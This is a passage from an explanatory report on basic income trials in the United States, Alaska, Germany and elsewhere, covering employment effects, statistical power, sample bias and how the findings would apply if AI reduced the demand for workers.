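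| Wales, 2022–2025 | Care leavers aged 18, £1,280 a month after tax for two years | Later Welsh care leavers and English ones | No estimate yet | Payment to a whole age group without selection by income | Other young people, and everyone older |

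## American trials, the Alaska dividend and lottery winners

The trial that critics of a UBI cite most often ran in the United States from November 2020 to October 2023. Two charities paid $1,000 a month, with no conditions, to 1,000 people on low incomes, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. OpenResearch, the nonprofit that Altman founded, studied the participants. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) reported the results for work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* and revised them in January 2026.

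### $1,000 a month for three years

Participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in 19 counties in and around Chicago and Dallas. Their average household income was $29,900 a year, which the payment raised by about 40%. The charities left out people on disability benefits or in subsidised housing, who could have lost that support by taking the money.

Before the draw, everyone received $50 a month, for up to a year for the earliest recruits. People who were going to lose interest could leave during this period without distorting the comparison. The $50 also gave the control group a reason to keep answering questions. In the third year, 96% of participants answered the main survey, compared with less than a third in Finland. For about 1,900 people, the researchers could also check the answers against employers' reports to state unemployment insurance agencies.

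| Measure | Control group | Difference for recipients | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, according to surveys | 74% | −2.3 points | −4.7 to +0.1 |
| Employed, according to employers' reports | 61% | −6.6 points | −10.5 to −2.7 |
| Employed, both sources combined | 63% | −4.1 points | −7.4 to −0.8 |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
| Hours per week, participant and partner together | 40.7 | −2.5 | −4.0 to −1.0 |

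Employers' reports miss a lot of freelance and gig work, so a recipient who left a warehouse to drive for an app would seem to have stopped working. Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients made such moves. Survey results can also be wrong if people overstate how much they work. The researchers prefer the combined figure, a fall of 4.1 points. The estimate was 3.9 points in an earlier revision of the paper, which some other economists quote.

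Hours fell mostly because fewer people had jobs, rather than because employed people worked shorter weeks. Employed people in the control group worked about 41 hours a week. If 2.3 more people in every hundred had no job, average hours would fall by 0.9, which is most of the 1.3-hour drop. The German trial produced almost the same drop, 1.35 hours, but people there kept their jobs and a few seem to have moved to part-time work. Low-paid Americans may find it harder to make that move. Before the trial, 44% of the participants who had jobs wanted to work more or fewer hours than they did.

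Partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did, so a study of recipients alone would have missed about half the effect. Excluding the payments, household income was about $3,200 a year lower than in the control group, and the recipient's own income was about $1,800 lower. These are the researchers' preferred estimates. They got the household figure by scaling down a difference of about $4,300 in survey answers, and the recipient figure by combining survey answers with employers' reports. Recipients earned less than they otherwise would have, but not necessarily less than before, because wages for low-paid workers were rising fast at the time.

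The gap between the groups grew during the second year and narrowed in some quarters near the end, when recipients searched harder for work. After the payments stopped, it shrank further and was no longer statistically significant. This was a better result than in Barcelona, where the paid group stayed behind for months.

### Where the time went

Participants used a phone app on randomly chosen days to record what they did in 15-minute intervals. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and some on travel other than commuting. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work or self-improvement.

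Supporters of a UBI expect some people to use the money to wait for a better job. Recipients were out of work for 0.8 months longer than the control group, which averaged 7.8 months. They were also more likely to apply for jobs, though they sent fewer applications. But Vivalt and colleagues compared 35 features of participants' work, including benefits, job security and how managers treated them, and found that recipients' jobs were no better. Recipients' hourly pay was 13 cents lower, and the data rule out a rise of more than 58 cents.

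Recipients as a whole did not study significantly more, despite stories of people who went back to school. Those in their twenties may have studied more and worked less, but the increase in study could be chance. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but the share who started one, or were close to someone who did, hardly changed. The data don't rule out an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points.

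The money made American participants happier for about a year, after which their reported happiness returned to the control group's level. In Germany the gain outlasted the payments, perhaps partly because participants saved about a third of the money, while the Americans seem to have saved almost none.

These results count against the idea that cash pays for itself through better jobs and more training. But they don't show people giving up work in large numbers, since about 96 in 100 recipients made the same choice about having a job as they would have without the money. Few recipients paid much tax, so the fall in work cost the government only about 4 cents for each dollar paid out, less than in Germany or Barcelona. Vivalt and colleagues add that recipients' choices show how much they value time away from work. Trials can't settle whether taxpayers should pay for that time, because that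 is a political question.

Before the results came out, the researchers asked economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research to predict them. The economists came close on how much people would work but were too optimistic about wages and education.

### The 122 local pilots

The Daily Economy's case against a UBI, *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show*, relies on a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) collected every US scheme they could find that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid regular, unconditional cash for a limited period. The 122 schemes gave $481 million to about 41,000 people. Only 52 had published results for individuals. Of those, 35 had chosen recipients at random, and 30 of the 35 reported on employment.

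Across the 30 pilots, employment rose by 0.8 percentage points on average, with results ranging from a fall of 18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 in Denver. In the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, employment fell by 3.2 points on average. The changes were −5 points in Compton, California, −4.1 in the OpenResearch pilot, −4 in Los Angeles and +0.2 in Chelsea, Massachusetts. Small pilots produce more extreme results by chance, which is one reason to trust large ones more.

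Both averages count each pilot equally, so Denver's 402 recipients count as much as the 3,202 in Los Angeles. If each recipient counts equally instead, the figures that Corinth and Mayhew list for the 30 pilots average a fall of about 0.4 points. Campaigners and critics can therefore each cite an accurate figure from the same paper.

The Daily Economy calls the four large studies "bigger and more credible". The OpenResearch study deserves that description, but the Los Angeles pilot, which supplied more than half of the four studies' recipients, had lost 55% of its original participants by the end. The Chelsea pilot paid people for only about nine months. Corinth and Mayhew could calculate dropout rates for 26 pilots, and the average was 37%. The median of the 30 pilots paid only about 150 people.

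All 30 pilots also ran at least partly during the pandemic or soon afterwards. The federal government sent most adults $3,200 in three instalments in 2020 and 2021 and gave parents larger tax credits, so control groups had extra cash too. Corinth opposes a UBI, but he is more cautious in this paper than the people who quote it. He and Mayhew say that the pilots differ too much to combine credibly, and they found no clear pattern linking a pilot's results to its dates.

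*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. It was published by the Economic Security Project, a campaign group that has funded such pilots. Some of its evidence comes from randomised trials, but much of it compares recipients with themselves at an earlier date. In Seattle, for example, employment among participants rose from 37% to 66%. Programmes like this often recruit people who are out of work. Many of them would have found jobs anyway, especially while the economy was recovering, and without a control group nobody can tell how many.

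The group also reports that full-time employment in Ithaca, New York, rose by ten points among recipients. Corinth and Mayhew list that pilot's effect on having any job as zero. Both could be right if people moved from part-time to full-time work, but that would be a smaller gain than a reader might assume. The campaigners mention that single parents in the OpenResearch trial were less likely to hold two jobs and had more time with their children, but they leave out the fall in employment. Among recipients as a whole, most of the reduction came from people leaving their main job, and the diaries showed no clear change in time spent with children.

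Counts of the pilots vary by source. Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) puts the number at more than 250 over the past decade.

### The experiments of 1968 to 1982

The US government's negative income tax experiments are older, but they produced some of the clearest evidence that cash reduces work. The four experiments took place in New Jersey and Pennsylvania; rural Iowa and North Carolina; Gary, Indiana; and Seattle and Denver. About 8,700 people took part, according to Corinth and Mayhew. Each family in the paid group had a guaranteed income, and the payment shrank as the family earned more.

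In 1985 the economist Philip Robins compared the four trials. On average, husbands worked the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year less than the control group, wives and single mothers about three weeks less, and teenagers and other young people about four weeks less. With a 40-hour week, that comes to roughly 1.5, 2.3 and 3.1 hours a week. The reduction for husbands was close to that in the OpenResearch trial, although OpenResearch's recipients could keep their $1,000 whatever they earned.

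Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2023), in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, cite a newer estimate that payments in the Seattle and Denver trial, the most generous of the four trials, cut employment by 3.3 percentage points and earnings by 7.4%.

Bibler and colleagues note that under-reporting explains part of the measured fall in employment. Suppose a man in the paid group earned $100 a week from a second job, and the scheme cut his payment by 50 cents for each dollar he declared. He would gain $50 a week by hiding the job. A man in the control group had no such incentive, so paid families would seem to work less even if both groups worked the same hours.

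Dropout could exaggerate the effect as well. A family in the paid group might receive nothing once its earnings rose, leaving it little reason to keep answering questions. If such families left, the paid group would contain too many people who worked little. OpenResearch avoided the first problem because its payment didn't depend on earnings, and largely avoided the second by keeping almost everyone in the study.

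Early analyses of the 1970s data also suggested that the payments broke up marriages, which alarmed politicians. OpenResearch's recipients were no more likely to divorce or separate than the control group. Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026), in *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, found that the money hardly changed how couples in the trial divided their work.

### Alaska's dividend and its synthetic twin

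Alaska has paid a dividend to nearly all its residents every year since 1982. Children get the same amount as adults, so an average household receives about $3,900 a year. The payment has no end date, and it is the longest-running test of a universal payment in a rich country. But because nearly everyone in Alaska gets it, there is no control group within the state.

Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states. In an invented example, 64% of Alaskan adults have jobs before the dividend, compared with 66% in one state and 60% in another. An average that gives the first state two-thirds of the weight and the second one-third also comes to 64%. Years later, the two states are at 69% and 63%, so the same weighted average is 67%, which is the best guess at what Alaska's rate would have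 been without the dividend. If Alaska's actual rate is 66%, the estimated effect of the dividend is minus one percentage point.

The researchers compared employment in Alaska with a blend of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota, which they also matched to Alaska on age, education and industry. To see how large a gap in employment could arise by chance, they repeated the comparison 1,836 times, pretending that a dividend had begun in some other state or year. In 94% of these tests the gap was larger than Alaska's.

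From 1982 to 2014, Alaska's employment rate was 0.1 percentage points higher than that of a weighted blend of other states, with a confidence interval from −3.0 to +3.3. The share of the population working part-time was 1.8 points higher, a rise of 17%, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.2. The increase was largest among married women, at 3.5 points.

Jones and Marinescu think two effects may have cancelled out. From a study of Swedish lottery winners, they calculate that the income effect of a lifetime of dividends should cut employment by 1.7 points. But Alaskans also spend the money, and shops and restaurants hire people to serve them. The researchers assume that people spend half of the dividend, that 69% of that spending stays in the state, and that each $100,000 of spending creates 1.9 jobs. With an average dividend of $1,495 per person, this gives:

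jobs added per resident = 0.69 × 0.5 × 1.9 × (1,495 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0098

That is about one job for every hundred residents, so the two effects together predict a fall of 0.7 points. Recipients' spending seems to have created work in the Kenyan villages too.

The explanation is plausible, but the main evidence doesn't establish it, because the 1.7-point fall expected without a spending boost is well inside the interval from −3.0 to +3.3. The researchers looked for the boost more directly by separating industries that serve local people, such as restaurants, from industries that sell their goods elsewhere. As they had predicted, employment did not change in the first group and fell by 4.8 points in the second. But Alaska was so unlike the blended states on these two measures before 1982 that the comparison is weak, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

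The part-time result is also less secure than it looks. When Jones and Marinescu used the same blend of states for both outcomes instead of a separate blend for each, the estimated rise in part-time work shrank to 1.1 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. The estimated rise in employment was 3.2 points, which was significant.

Bibler and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate the dividend's long-run effect. Alaska finished its oil pipeline five years before the first dividend and abolished its income tax two years before. Jones and Marinescu found no sign that the end of the tax had changed employment, though they had only a couple of years of data.

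Bibler and colleagues instead compared the months after each autumn's payment with other months, in years with large and small dividends. An extra $1,000 per person led employed women to work 1.25 fewer hours a week in the months that followed, while men became 1.7 percentage points more likely to have a job. Together, these changes reduced the amount of work by 0.8% over a full year. There are signs of both effects, and the income effect seems somewhat larger. In a 2017 survey of Alaskans, 55% said the dividend made no difference to people's work, 21% said it encouraged work and 16% said it discouraged it.

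On a smaller scale, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina shares part of its casino profits among its members. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study of member families in which the payments had no effect on whether parents worked.

### Lottery winners

Studies of lottery winners come closest to measuring a pure income effect that lasts for life. Chance decides which ticket buyers win, so researchers can compare the earnings of big winners with those of similar players who won less or won at another time.

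According to Corinth and Mayhew, a 2024 study by Golosov and colleagues found that American lottery winners cut their yearly earnings by 52 cents for every extra dollar of yearly unearned income. A $100,000 prize spread over 35 years at 3% interest provides about $4,650 a year, so the winner would earn roughly $2,400 a year less.

Swedish winners responded less strongly. Jones and Marinescu report that a win of about $140,000 lowered the chance of having a job by two percentage points. The difference between the two countries suggests that neither figure applies everywhere.

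### Earnings lost for each $100 paid

The results are easier to compare as earnings lost per $100 of cash received. In the OpenResearch trial, the extra payment was $950 a month, or $11,400 a year, and household earnings fell by $3,200, or $28 per $100. The 1970s experiments led to an estimate that people work about 1% less when their income rises by 10%, which implies a loss of up to $10 per $100 for a family that lives mainly on wages. The Alaskan figures are rougher because they rely on Jones and Marinescu's estimate that dividends equal about 7% of pay in the state, and on the assumption that pay falls in line with work.

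| Evidence | Change in work | Earnings lost per $100 received |
|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, recipient only | 1.3 fewer hours a week | $16 |
| OpenResearch, whole household | 2.4 fewer hours a week | $28 |
| 1970s experiments | 1.5 to 3.1 fewer hours a week, depending on the family member | Up to $10 from the extra money, more once the withdrawal of the payment counts |
| Alaska, compared with other states | No clear change in employment | Anything from a loss of about $60 to a gain of about $70 |
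| Alaska, in the months after payment | 0.8% less work a year for each $1,000 per person | About $17 |
| American lottery winners | Not measured in hours | $52 |

The comparison between Alaska and other states can't rule out a loss as large as the one among American lottery winners, so it is much weaker evidence that a universal payment leaves work unchanged than its headline result suggests. The estimate based on the months after payment is more useful, and is close to OpenResearch's figure for individual recipients.

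Part of the gap between lottery winners and OpenResearch's recipients comes from differences in income. Lottery players tend to have higher incomes, and Golosov and colleagues found that better-off winners cut their earnings more. Vivalt and colleagues found the same pattern among their participants, even though all of them had modest incomes. People with more money can more easily afford to lose some pay.

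OpenResearch's recipients used nearly all the money as it came in, partly by buying more and partly by working less, and their net worth hardly changed. The standard theory predicts that they would spread the money over the rest of their lives, saving about 90% of it and spending in total only about $95 a month more than the control group. Their households' earnings alone fell by almost three times that amount.

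This weakens a common criticism of short trials, that people don't change their lives for money that will soon stop. If people on low incomes treat each month's payment as money for that month, three years of payments may be a fair guide to how they would respond to permanent payments. A three-year trial would not capture slower changes, such as employers redesigning jobs or teenagers deciding they don't need a qualification.

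The lottery figure of $52, however, is a poor guide to how better-off people would respond to a UBI. A lottery winner keeps the prize, whereas the person on $48,000 in the four-person country would pay as much in extra tax as she received. The payments in Alaska, Chicago and Dallas came with no new tax on recipients, so they provide no evidence of how she would react.

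## What small and unrepresentative samples can and cannot show

Small samples and unrepresentative samples are separate problems, though people often treat them as one when they dismiss these trials. Estimates from a small trial are imprecise, and paying more people would make them more precise. If the participants differ from the population of interest, paying more people like them would only improve the estimate for that group. The German trial, which paid 107 single people aged 21 to 40, had both problems.

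### What 107 people could show

The German recipients worked an estimated 1.35 hours a week less than they would have without the money. The standard error was 1.02 hours, so the 95% confidence interval is:

−1.35 ± 1.96 × 1.02 = −3.3 to +0.6 hours

For someone on a 38-hour week, that range runs from working almost 9% less, which would matter for public finances, to working slightly more.

Researchers can calculate before a trial how small an effect they could expect to find. The calculation starts from statistical power, which J-PAL defines as the probability of rejecting the assumption of no effect when that assumption is false. Most researchers aim for 80%. An estimate counts as statistically significant when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly that large, chance will leave about half of all estimates short of the line, so the power is only 50%.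 If the true effect is another 0.84 standard errors from zero, about 80% of estimates will cross the line. Adding the two numbers gives the minimum detectable effect:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The smallest change in weekly hours that the German trial could reliably detect is 2.8 times the standard error of 1.02, or nearly 3 hours. If the payment really cut work by 1.35 hours a week, only about one in four trials of this size would produce a significant result. Those results would all overstate the true reduction by nearly half or more, because an estimate has to reach about 2 hours to be significant.

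In their manual *Power calculation for causal inference in social science*, Djimeu and Houndolo (2016) warn researchers not to report that a programme had no effect if their sample was too small to detect a meaningful one. By that standard, the German trial is not proof that a basic income leaves working hours unchanged.

### One effect, two headlines

The American trial by OpenResearch found a reduction of 1.29 working hours a week, with a standard error of 0.63 and a confidence interval of 0.1 to 2.5 hours. Miriam Witz, who coordinates research projects at the charity that paid the German participants, told UBIE, "The U.S. study found slight reductions in working hours, while we found none."

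The German trial's estimated reduction in working time is slightly larger than the American trial's, by less than four minutes a week. Only the American reduction was statistically significant, because that trial paid 1,000 people and so produced a more precise estimate. If the true reduction is about 1.3 hours a week in both countries, even the American trial had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting it. An exact repeat could easily have missed it and led to headlines that cash doesn't affect work.

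The employment results are easy to misread in the same way. Bernhard and colleagues write that "Nobody entered unemployment because of the basic income", but they had employment records for only 99 recipients. Their interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about five, so it includes the American estimate, a fall of 4.1 points.

### Getting more from the same number of people

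With nearly ten times as many recipients, the American trial might have had a standard error well under half the German one. It was about 60% as large. Jakiela, in *Power Calculations*, gives a formula that helps explain why:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(1 / (P × (1 − P))) × √(σ² / N)

N is the number of participants, P is the share of them who get the payment, and σ measures how much the outcome varies from person to person. Hours varied more among the Americans, about a quarter of whom had no job, than among the Germans, nearly all of whom were working.

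Bernhard and colleagues also got more information from each participant in the German experiment. Before the payments began, a plain comparison of the two groups' weekly hours had a standard error of 1.46, which implies a minimum detectable effect of about 4 hours. They brought this effect down to nearly 3 hours by comparing people within matched blocks, measuring how much each person's hours had changed, and averaging several surveys. Achieving the same through recruitment alone would have required about twice as many recipients, at an extra cost of nearly €5 million.

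Matching people and measuring changes also guard against chance differences between the groups. Over the three years, recipients were on average 2.9 percentage points less likely to be employed than the control group. But they had already been about 2.6 points less likely before the first payment, so the estimated effect is only 0.3 points. But subtracting the earlier figure made the estimate for unemployment benefits less precise, because few participants received them and the amounts were erratic.

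The charity paid control group members only €10 per survey, but the trial already had almost 15 of them for each recipient. Even an unlimited number more would have cut the standard error of a simple comparison of the two groups by only about 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 1.35 hours, the charity would have needed roughly 475 recipients and €20 million in payments, instead of the €4.6 million it spent.

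Employers' records are accurate but sometimes less precise than surveys. In the American trial, the standard error for employment was 1.2 percentage points in the surveys, which covered 2,962 people, and 2.0 points in the employers' reports, which covered 1,907. Vivalt and colleagues still give priority to the reports, partly because recipients and the control group were about equally likely to appear in them. The estimated fall in employment was 2.3 points in the surveys and 6.6 in the reports. If recipients told interviewers that they were working when they weren't, ten times as many interviews would have made the survey estimate more precise without correcting that error.

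Most of the American local pilots were far less precise. The median pilot in Corinth and Mayhew's collection had 151 recipients, and the median control group had 175 people. If about half of participants work, a pilot of that size has a minimum detectable effect of roughly 15 percentage points, which rises to about 20 with the average dropout rate of 37%. A finding of "no significant effect on employment" from such a pilot is almost no evidence about employment, because even a very large fall could go undetected. The results of the 30 pilots had a standard deviation of 8.4 points, and chance alone would produce one of 5.5 to 7 points in pilots that size. Much of the difference between the pilots that people quote as successes and failures is therefore probably noise.

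### Whom the trials leave out

Suppose a payment leads single people to work one hour a week less and parents to work four hours less. In a country where 40% of adults are parents, the average reduction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 hours. A trial that admits only single people will produce an estimate of about one hour, and enrolling a million of them would bring that estimate closer to one hour, not to 2.2.

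Researchers sometimes make a sample less representative to get a more precise estimate, because outcomes vary less among similar people. Bernhard and colleagues, for example, improved their comparison by discarding the worst-matched blocks, but this also removed some unusual people from the sample.

Over two million Germans volunteered to receive the money. People who want to cut their hours have more reason to apply than people who love their jobs, which would make the fall in work look too large. Committed supporters of a UBI might instead keep working to prove a point. The charity invited equal numbers of supporters and opponents, but this didn't balance the other reasons for applying, so the direction of the bias is unknown. OpenResearch handled the problem better by sending out letters that offered "$50 or more" a month, too little to tempt anyone who was planning a career break. Its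 participants still differed a little from the eligible population in the same counties. For example, 20% had a degree, against 16%. Graduates seem to have reduced their work less than other recipients, so this may make the American effect look slightly too small. Finland avoided the problem by drawing names from a register and making participation compulsory.

Neither the German nor the American trial enrolled anyone over 40. In the American trial, people in their twenties reduced their work more than people in their thirties, so a sample of young adults may exaggerate the national effect. But a 60-year-old warehouse worker with a bad back might use $1,000 a month to retire five years early, and the trials would miss that.

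Jürgen Schupp, who led the German research, told UBIE that high earners would be less likely to change their behaviour for €1,200 a month. In American studies, however, better-off recipients and lottery winners cut their earnings more than poorer ones did. Experiments that exclude people above an income limit therefore probably understate how much extra money reduces work among people in general. But a UBI would take money from high earners, and Vivalt and colleagues point out that this changes the calculation. If richer people respond more strongly to each dollar, losing money should increase their work by more than gaining it reduces poorer people's work. The taxes would also reduce what high earners keep from an extra hour, though, which would discourage them from working more.

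**Household type.** The German trial paid only people who lived alone, so it could not show whether partners would also cut their hours, as they did in the American trial. In the average local American pilot, 71% of recipients were women, 74% had children and only 15% were married. Half were Black, compared with 23% of poor Americans. The results of these pilots therefore mostly reflect low-income mothers, and in Barcelona it was mainly women and parents who worked less. Moffitt (1981) notes in *The negative income tax* that the experiments of the 1970s covered only married couples in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the rural sites, and only Black families in Gary.

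**People on benefits.** In Finland and the Dutch cities, all participants started on benefits, so almost none had a full-time job to leave. That makes the fall in work look too small. The German and American trials excluded people who relied on certain benefits. Many of those people were not working and had no hours to cut, and some might have taken a job if they could have kept the payment. Leaving them out probably makes the fall look too large.

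Many adults in the poor villages of the Kenyan trial could open a shop or buy livestock once they had some cash. A warehouse worker in Dallas has fewer opportunities like that. The Kenyan results therefore probably understate how much a basic income would reduce work in a rich country.

Statisticians can partly correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the groups it under-represents. If 20% of the sample are parents and 40% of the country are, each parent's data gets twice the weight. Weighting can't help when a group is missing altogether, because there is no data from that group to weight.

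### What a bigger trial would leave unchanged

**The payments end.** A recipient who gives up a good job for three years may struggle to get it back, so most people with steady work will be cautious. A lifelong payment could reduce work more. The Seattle and Denver experiment in the 1970s tested this by giving some families payments for three years and others for five. In the original analysis, men and women in two-parent households reduced their work significantly more under the five-year plan. But *Are there treatment duration differences*, a re-examination of the data, points out that about 60% of the households were also in a job-training experiment, and that the original analysis made strong assumptions about how the training affected them. In Kenya, people in villages with twelve years of payments worked about the same number of hours as people in villages with two, though the estimates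 are too imprecise to reveal a modest difference.

The American recipients spent each payment roughly as it arrived, so their response may be a fair guide to the first years of a permanent scheme, but not to its twentieth year. Corinth and Mayhew suggest that a permanent, universal payment could change attitudes to work. For example, someone may feel awkward about being the only one of their friends without a job, but less awkward if several of those friends have also stopped working.

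A small trial pays too few people to raise wages, so it misses the wage rise that would draw some people back to work under a national payment. Suppose a national payment makes people want to work 4% fewer hours at their current wage. Employers then compete for staff and wages rise. If each 1% rise leads workers to offer 0.3% more hours and employers to want 0.5% fewer, wages will settle about 5% higher and hours will fall by 2.5% instead of 4%. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect is reliable.

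A trial that pays only scattered individuals cannot show the effects of extra spending in shops, which could create jobs, or the possible rise in rents. Kenya's trial is the main exception because it paid whole villages, but even there Banerjee and colleagues could not tell whether prices had risen or fallen.

The largest gap may be that the cash trials don't raise anyone's taxes to fund the payments. The person on $48,000 in the four-person country would be no richer under a UBI, but if her take-home share of each extra dollar fell from 70 cents to 45, her take-home pay for an extra hour would fall by 36%. According to the 1970s estimates that Hoynes and Rothstein reported, people work 1% to 2% less when take-home pay per hour falls by 10%. At that rate, she would work about 4% to 7% less, or 1.4 to 2.9 fewer hours in a 40-hour week. Those estimates may not hold for such a large tax rise,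 but the effect that the trials leave out could easily be as large as the one they measured.

**Participants know that researchers are watching.** A recipient who hopes the scheme will become law has a reason to exaggerate her hours. Employers' records can correct for that, but not for a real change in behaviour. If she keeps a job she dislikes because she doesn't want to embarrass the campaign for basic income, her employer will correctly report that she is working. In Germany, a survey company handled contact with participants so that they wouldn't feel they were answering to the charity, but they still knew they were part of a much-publicised test of basic income.

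**The sponsor wants a particular answer.** Bernhard and colleagues say that the charity, Mein Grundeinkommen, largely determined who could take part. A computer then drew the recipients, so this doesn't bias the comparison between the two groups, but it does affect whom they represent. Schupp told UBIE that his team worked independently. The charity's stake is clearer in how it uses the findings. Witz described the "zero effect" on labour market participation as a satisfying confirmation. She also said that the charity was commissioning a study of a national basic income without "false assumptions like decreased work activity". Such a study would assume no change in working hours, whereas the trial's best estimate is a loss of 1.35 hours a week.

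A sponsor's hopes don't always shape a study's results. Altman founded OpenResearch and had long supported cash payments, yet its researchers published findings that his opponents now quote.

### Does it help that the trials agree?

Defenders of the trials can fairly reply that researchers have found modest effects in very different places and announced in advance what they would measure, and that pooled studies cover far more people than any single trial.

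Pre-registration, or announcing the plan in advance, stops researchers from measuring fifty outcomes and reporting the three that came out well. Vivalt and colleagues decided beforehand to give the later main survey 70% of the weight and the earlier one 30%, and they set stricter standards for results they had not planned to test. The fall in recipients' hours passed that stricter test, but the fall in their partners' hours did not, because the researchers had not listed it as an outcome in advance. The partners' result is plausible, especially since household income fell by more than individual income, but it is less certain than the result for recipients.

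Pooling makes an estimate more precise by giving more weight to precise studies. If the German and American trials measured the same true effect, the American one would get 72% of the weight, and the combined estimate would be a reduction of 1.3 hours, with an interval of 0.3 to 2.4 hours. This is a better summary than "one trial found an effect and one didn't", though the payments and participants differed.

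Studies in poorer countries have generally not found that cash transfers discourage work. Bernhard and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Banerjee, Hanna, Kreindler and Olken, which found no systematic evidence of such an effect. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) found that work increased on average across 72 programmes, and a later version (Crosta and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the results provide no evidence that cash makes people dependent. This is strong evidence about poor households in poor countries, but it is of little use for predicting the effects of cash in Dallas, where few people are held back by the lack of a small investment such as a $300 sewing machine.

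Pooling studies narrows the interval around their average estimate but does not correct a flaw they all share. Suppose a permanent payment would cut work by 2.5 hours a week, but trials find an average cut of only 1.5 hours because their payments are temporary. One trial with a standard error of 1 hour would have an interval from a cut of about 3.5 hours to a slight increase, which includes the true effect. Ten such trials pooled would have an interval from a cut of 2.1 hours to a cut of 0.9, which excludes it.

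Similar results from different trials are reassuring only about flaws the trials don't share. Finland's government chose recipients at random and made participation compulsory, while a German charity recruited volunteers. Some researchers used employers' records and others used surveys. Agreement despite these differences is good reason to doubt that the use of volunteers, sponsors' influence or dishonest answers explain all the findings. But all the European and recent American trials were temporary, paid too few people to change a national economy, and raised nobody's general taxes to fund the payments, so their agreement provides no reassurance about the effects of permanent payments, national scale or higher taxes.

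Evidence is more useful as a check on the pilots if it has different flaws. Corinth and Mayhew calculate that in the four largest American pilots, a 10% rise in income reduced employment by about 1.8% on average. They cite an almost identical figure, 1.7%, for Swedish lottery winners. The winners keep their money for good and have no campaign to please, so the match suggests that the pilots' estimate of the income effect is not far off. However, the comparison covers only the income effect, and American lottery winners responded much more strongly.

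Economists have relied on the experiments of the 1970s for forty years, including for the estimates behind the tax example above, but two recent papers cast doubt on the accepted results. Riddell and Riddell (2024), in *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax*, found that random assignment had failed in Gary and Seattle, so differences between the groups there may not reflect the payments. In Denver and in Manitoba, Canada, where it had worked, they found that the payments increased work among single mothers, whereas earlier estimates were all negative. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments*, found that two-parent families in New Jersey, Denver and Manitoba reduced their work by much more than the accepted figures suggest. The old average may therefore have hidden opposite responses from single mothers and two-parent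 families. If the person on $48,000 is married with children, she might cut her hours by more than the earlier calculation implies.

### Trials that would answer more

Better designs exist for most of these problems, but the most useful ones are expensive. Paying 5,000 adults in each of 20 towns $1,000 a month would cost $1.2 billion a year, about a hundred times as much as OpenResearch's payments. A trial that included the taxes would be harder to run, because high earners would not volunteer to lose money. Only a government could do it, and it would have to tax some people more than others by lottery, which voters and courts might not accept.

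| Limitation | Trials it affects most | Design that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few recipients for a precise estimate | Germany, most American local pilots | Several hundred recipients or more, matched and measured before and after |
| Participants who volunteered | Germany, the Dutch cities, most American pilots | Names drawn from a population register, with automatic enrolment |
| Narrow limits on age, income or household type | Germany, OpenResearch, Finland, Barcelona, Ireland | A sample of all adults, including couples, parents and people near retirement |
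| Participants who stop answering | Los Angeles, Finland's wellbeing survey | Tax and employment records for everyone in the draw |
| Payments that end | All the cash trials, though Kenya's longest run for twelve years | Payments guaranteed for life, or several lengths assigned by lot |
| Too few recipients to move wages or prices | All the European trials, OpenResearch | Whole towns or regions chosen by lot, with enough of them to measure prices |
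| No general tax to fund the payments | All the cash trials; Barcelona's withdrawal of benefits partly imitates one | A compulsory government trial that raises participants' tax rates as well as paying them |
| Awareness of being studied | Ireland, Kenya, Germany, most American pilots | Official records, few surveys and no campaign around the trial |
| A sponsor with a stake in the answer | Germany, Kenya, some American pilots | Public funding, with independent researchers choosing the participants and publishing the plan and data |

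## Whether the findings apply when AI reduces the demand for workers

Even a trial with thousands of randomly chosen adults and lifelong payments could be a poor guide to an economy that is short of jobs. The cash trials measured labour supply (how much people want to work at a given wage), but AI could reduce labour demand (how much work employers want to buy). A warehouse worker in Dallas who received $1,000 a month could decide whether to keep her job. If a robot replaces her, she no longer has that choice, and what matters is whether she can live on the payment and find something else to do.

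### A town with a thousand workers

A hypothetical town shows why a fall in work would do less damage if jobs were scarce. At the start, 1,000 people work full-time for $20 an hour, and everyone who wants a job at that wage has one. The government then introduces a basic income, and 40 people would now rather not work, close to the four-point fall in OpenResearch's trial. As in the earlier example, each 1% rise in wages leads people to offer 0.3% more work and employers to want 0.5% less.

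| Situation | Wage before the payment | Wage after | People working before | People working after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough jobs | $20 | $21 | 1,000 | 975 |
| AI replaces 200 workers, wages don't fall | $20 | $20 | 800 | 800 |
| AI cuts demand by the same amount, wages fall | $15 | $16 | 925 | 900 |

When there are enough jobs, the town loses the output of 25 workers. If AI has already replaced 200 people and wages stay at $20, perhaps because of a minimum wage, more people want work than there are jobs. When 40 people stop working or looking for work, employers fill any vacancies with people who are unemployed. The town produces as much as before, and 160 people are looking for work instead of 200. The government loses little tax, because whoever takes over a job pays tax on it.

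If wages do fall, the payment again reduces the number of workers by 25. But an hour of work is worth about $15 instead of $20, so the lost output is about a quarter smaller.

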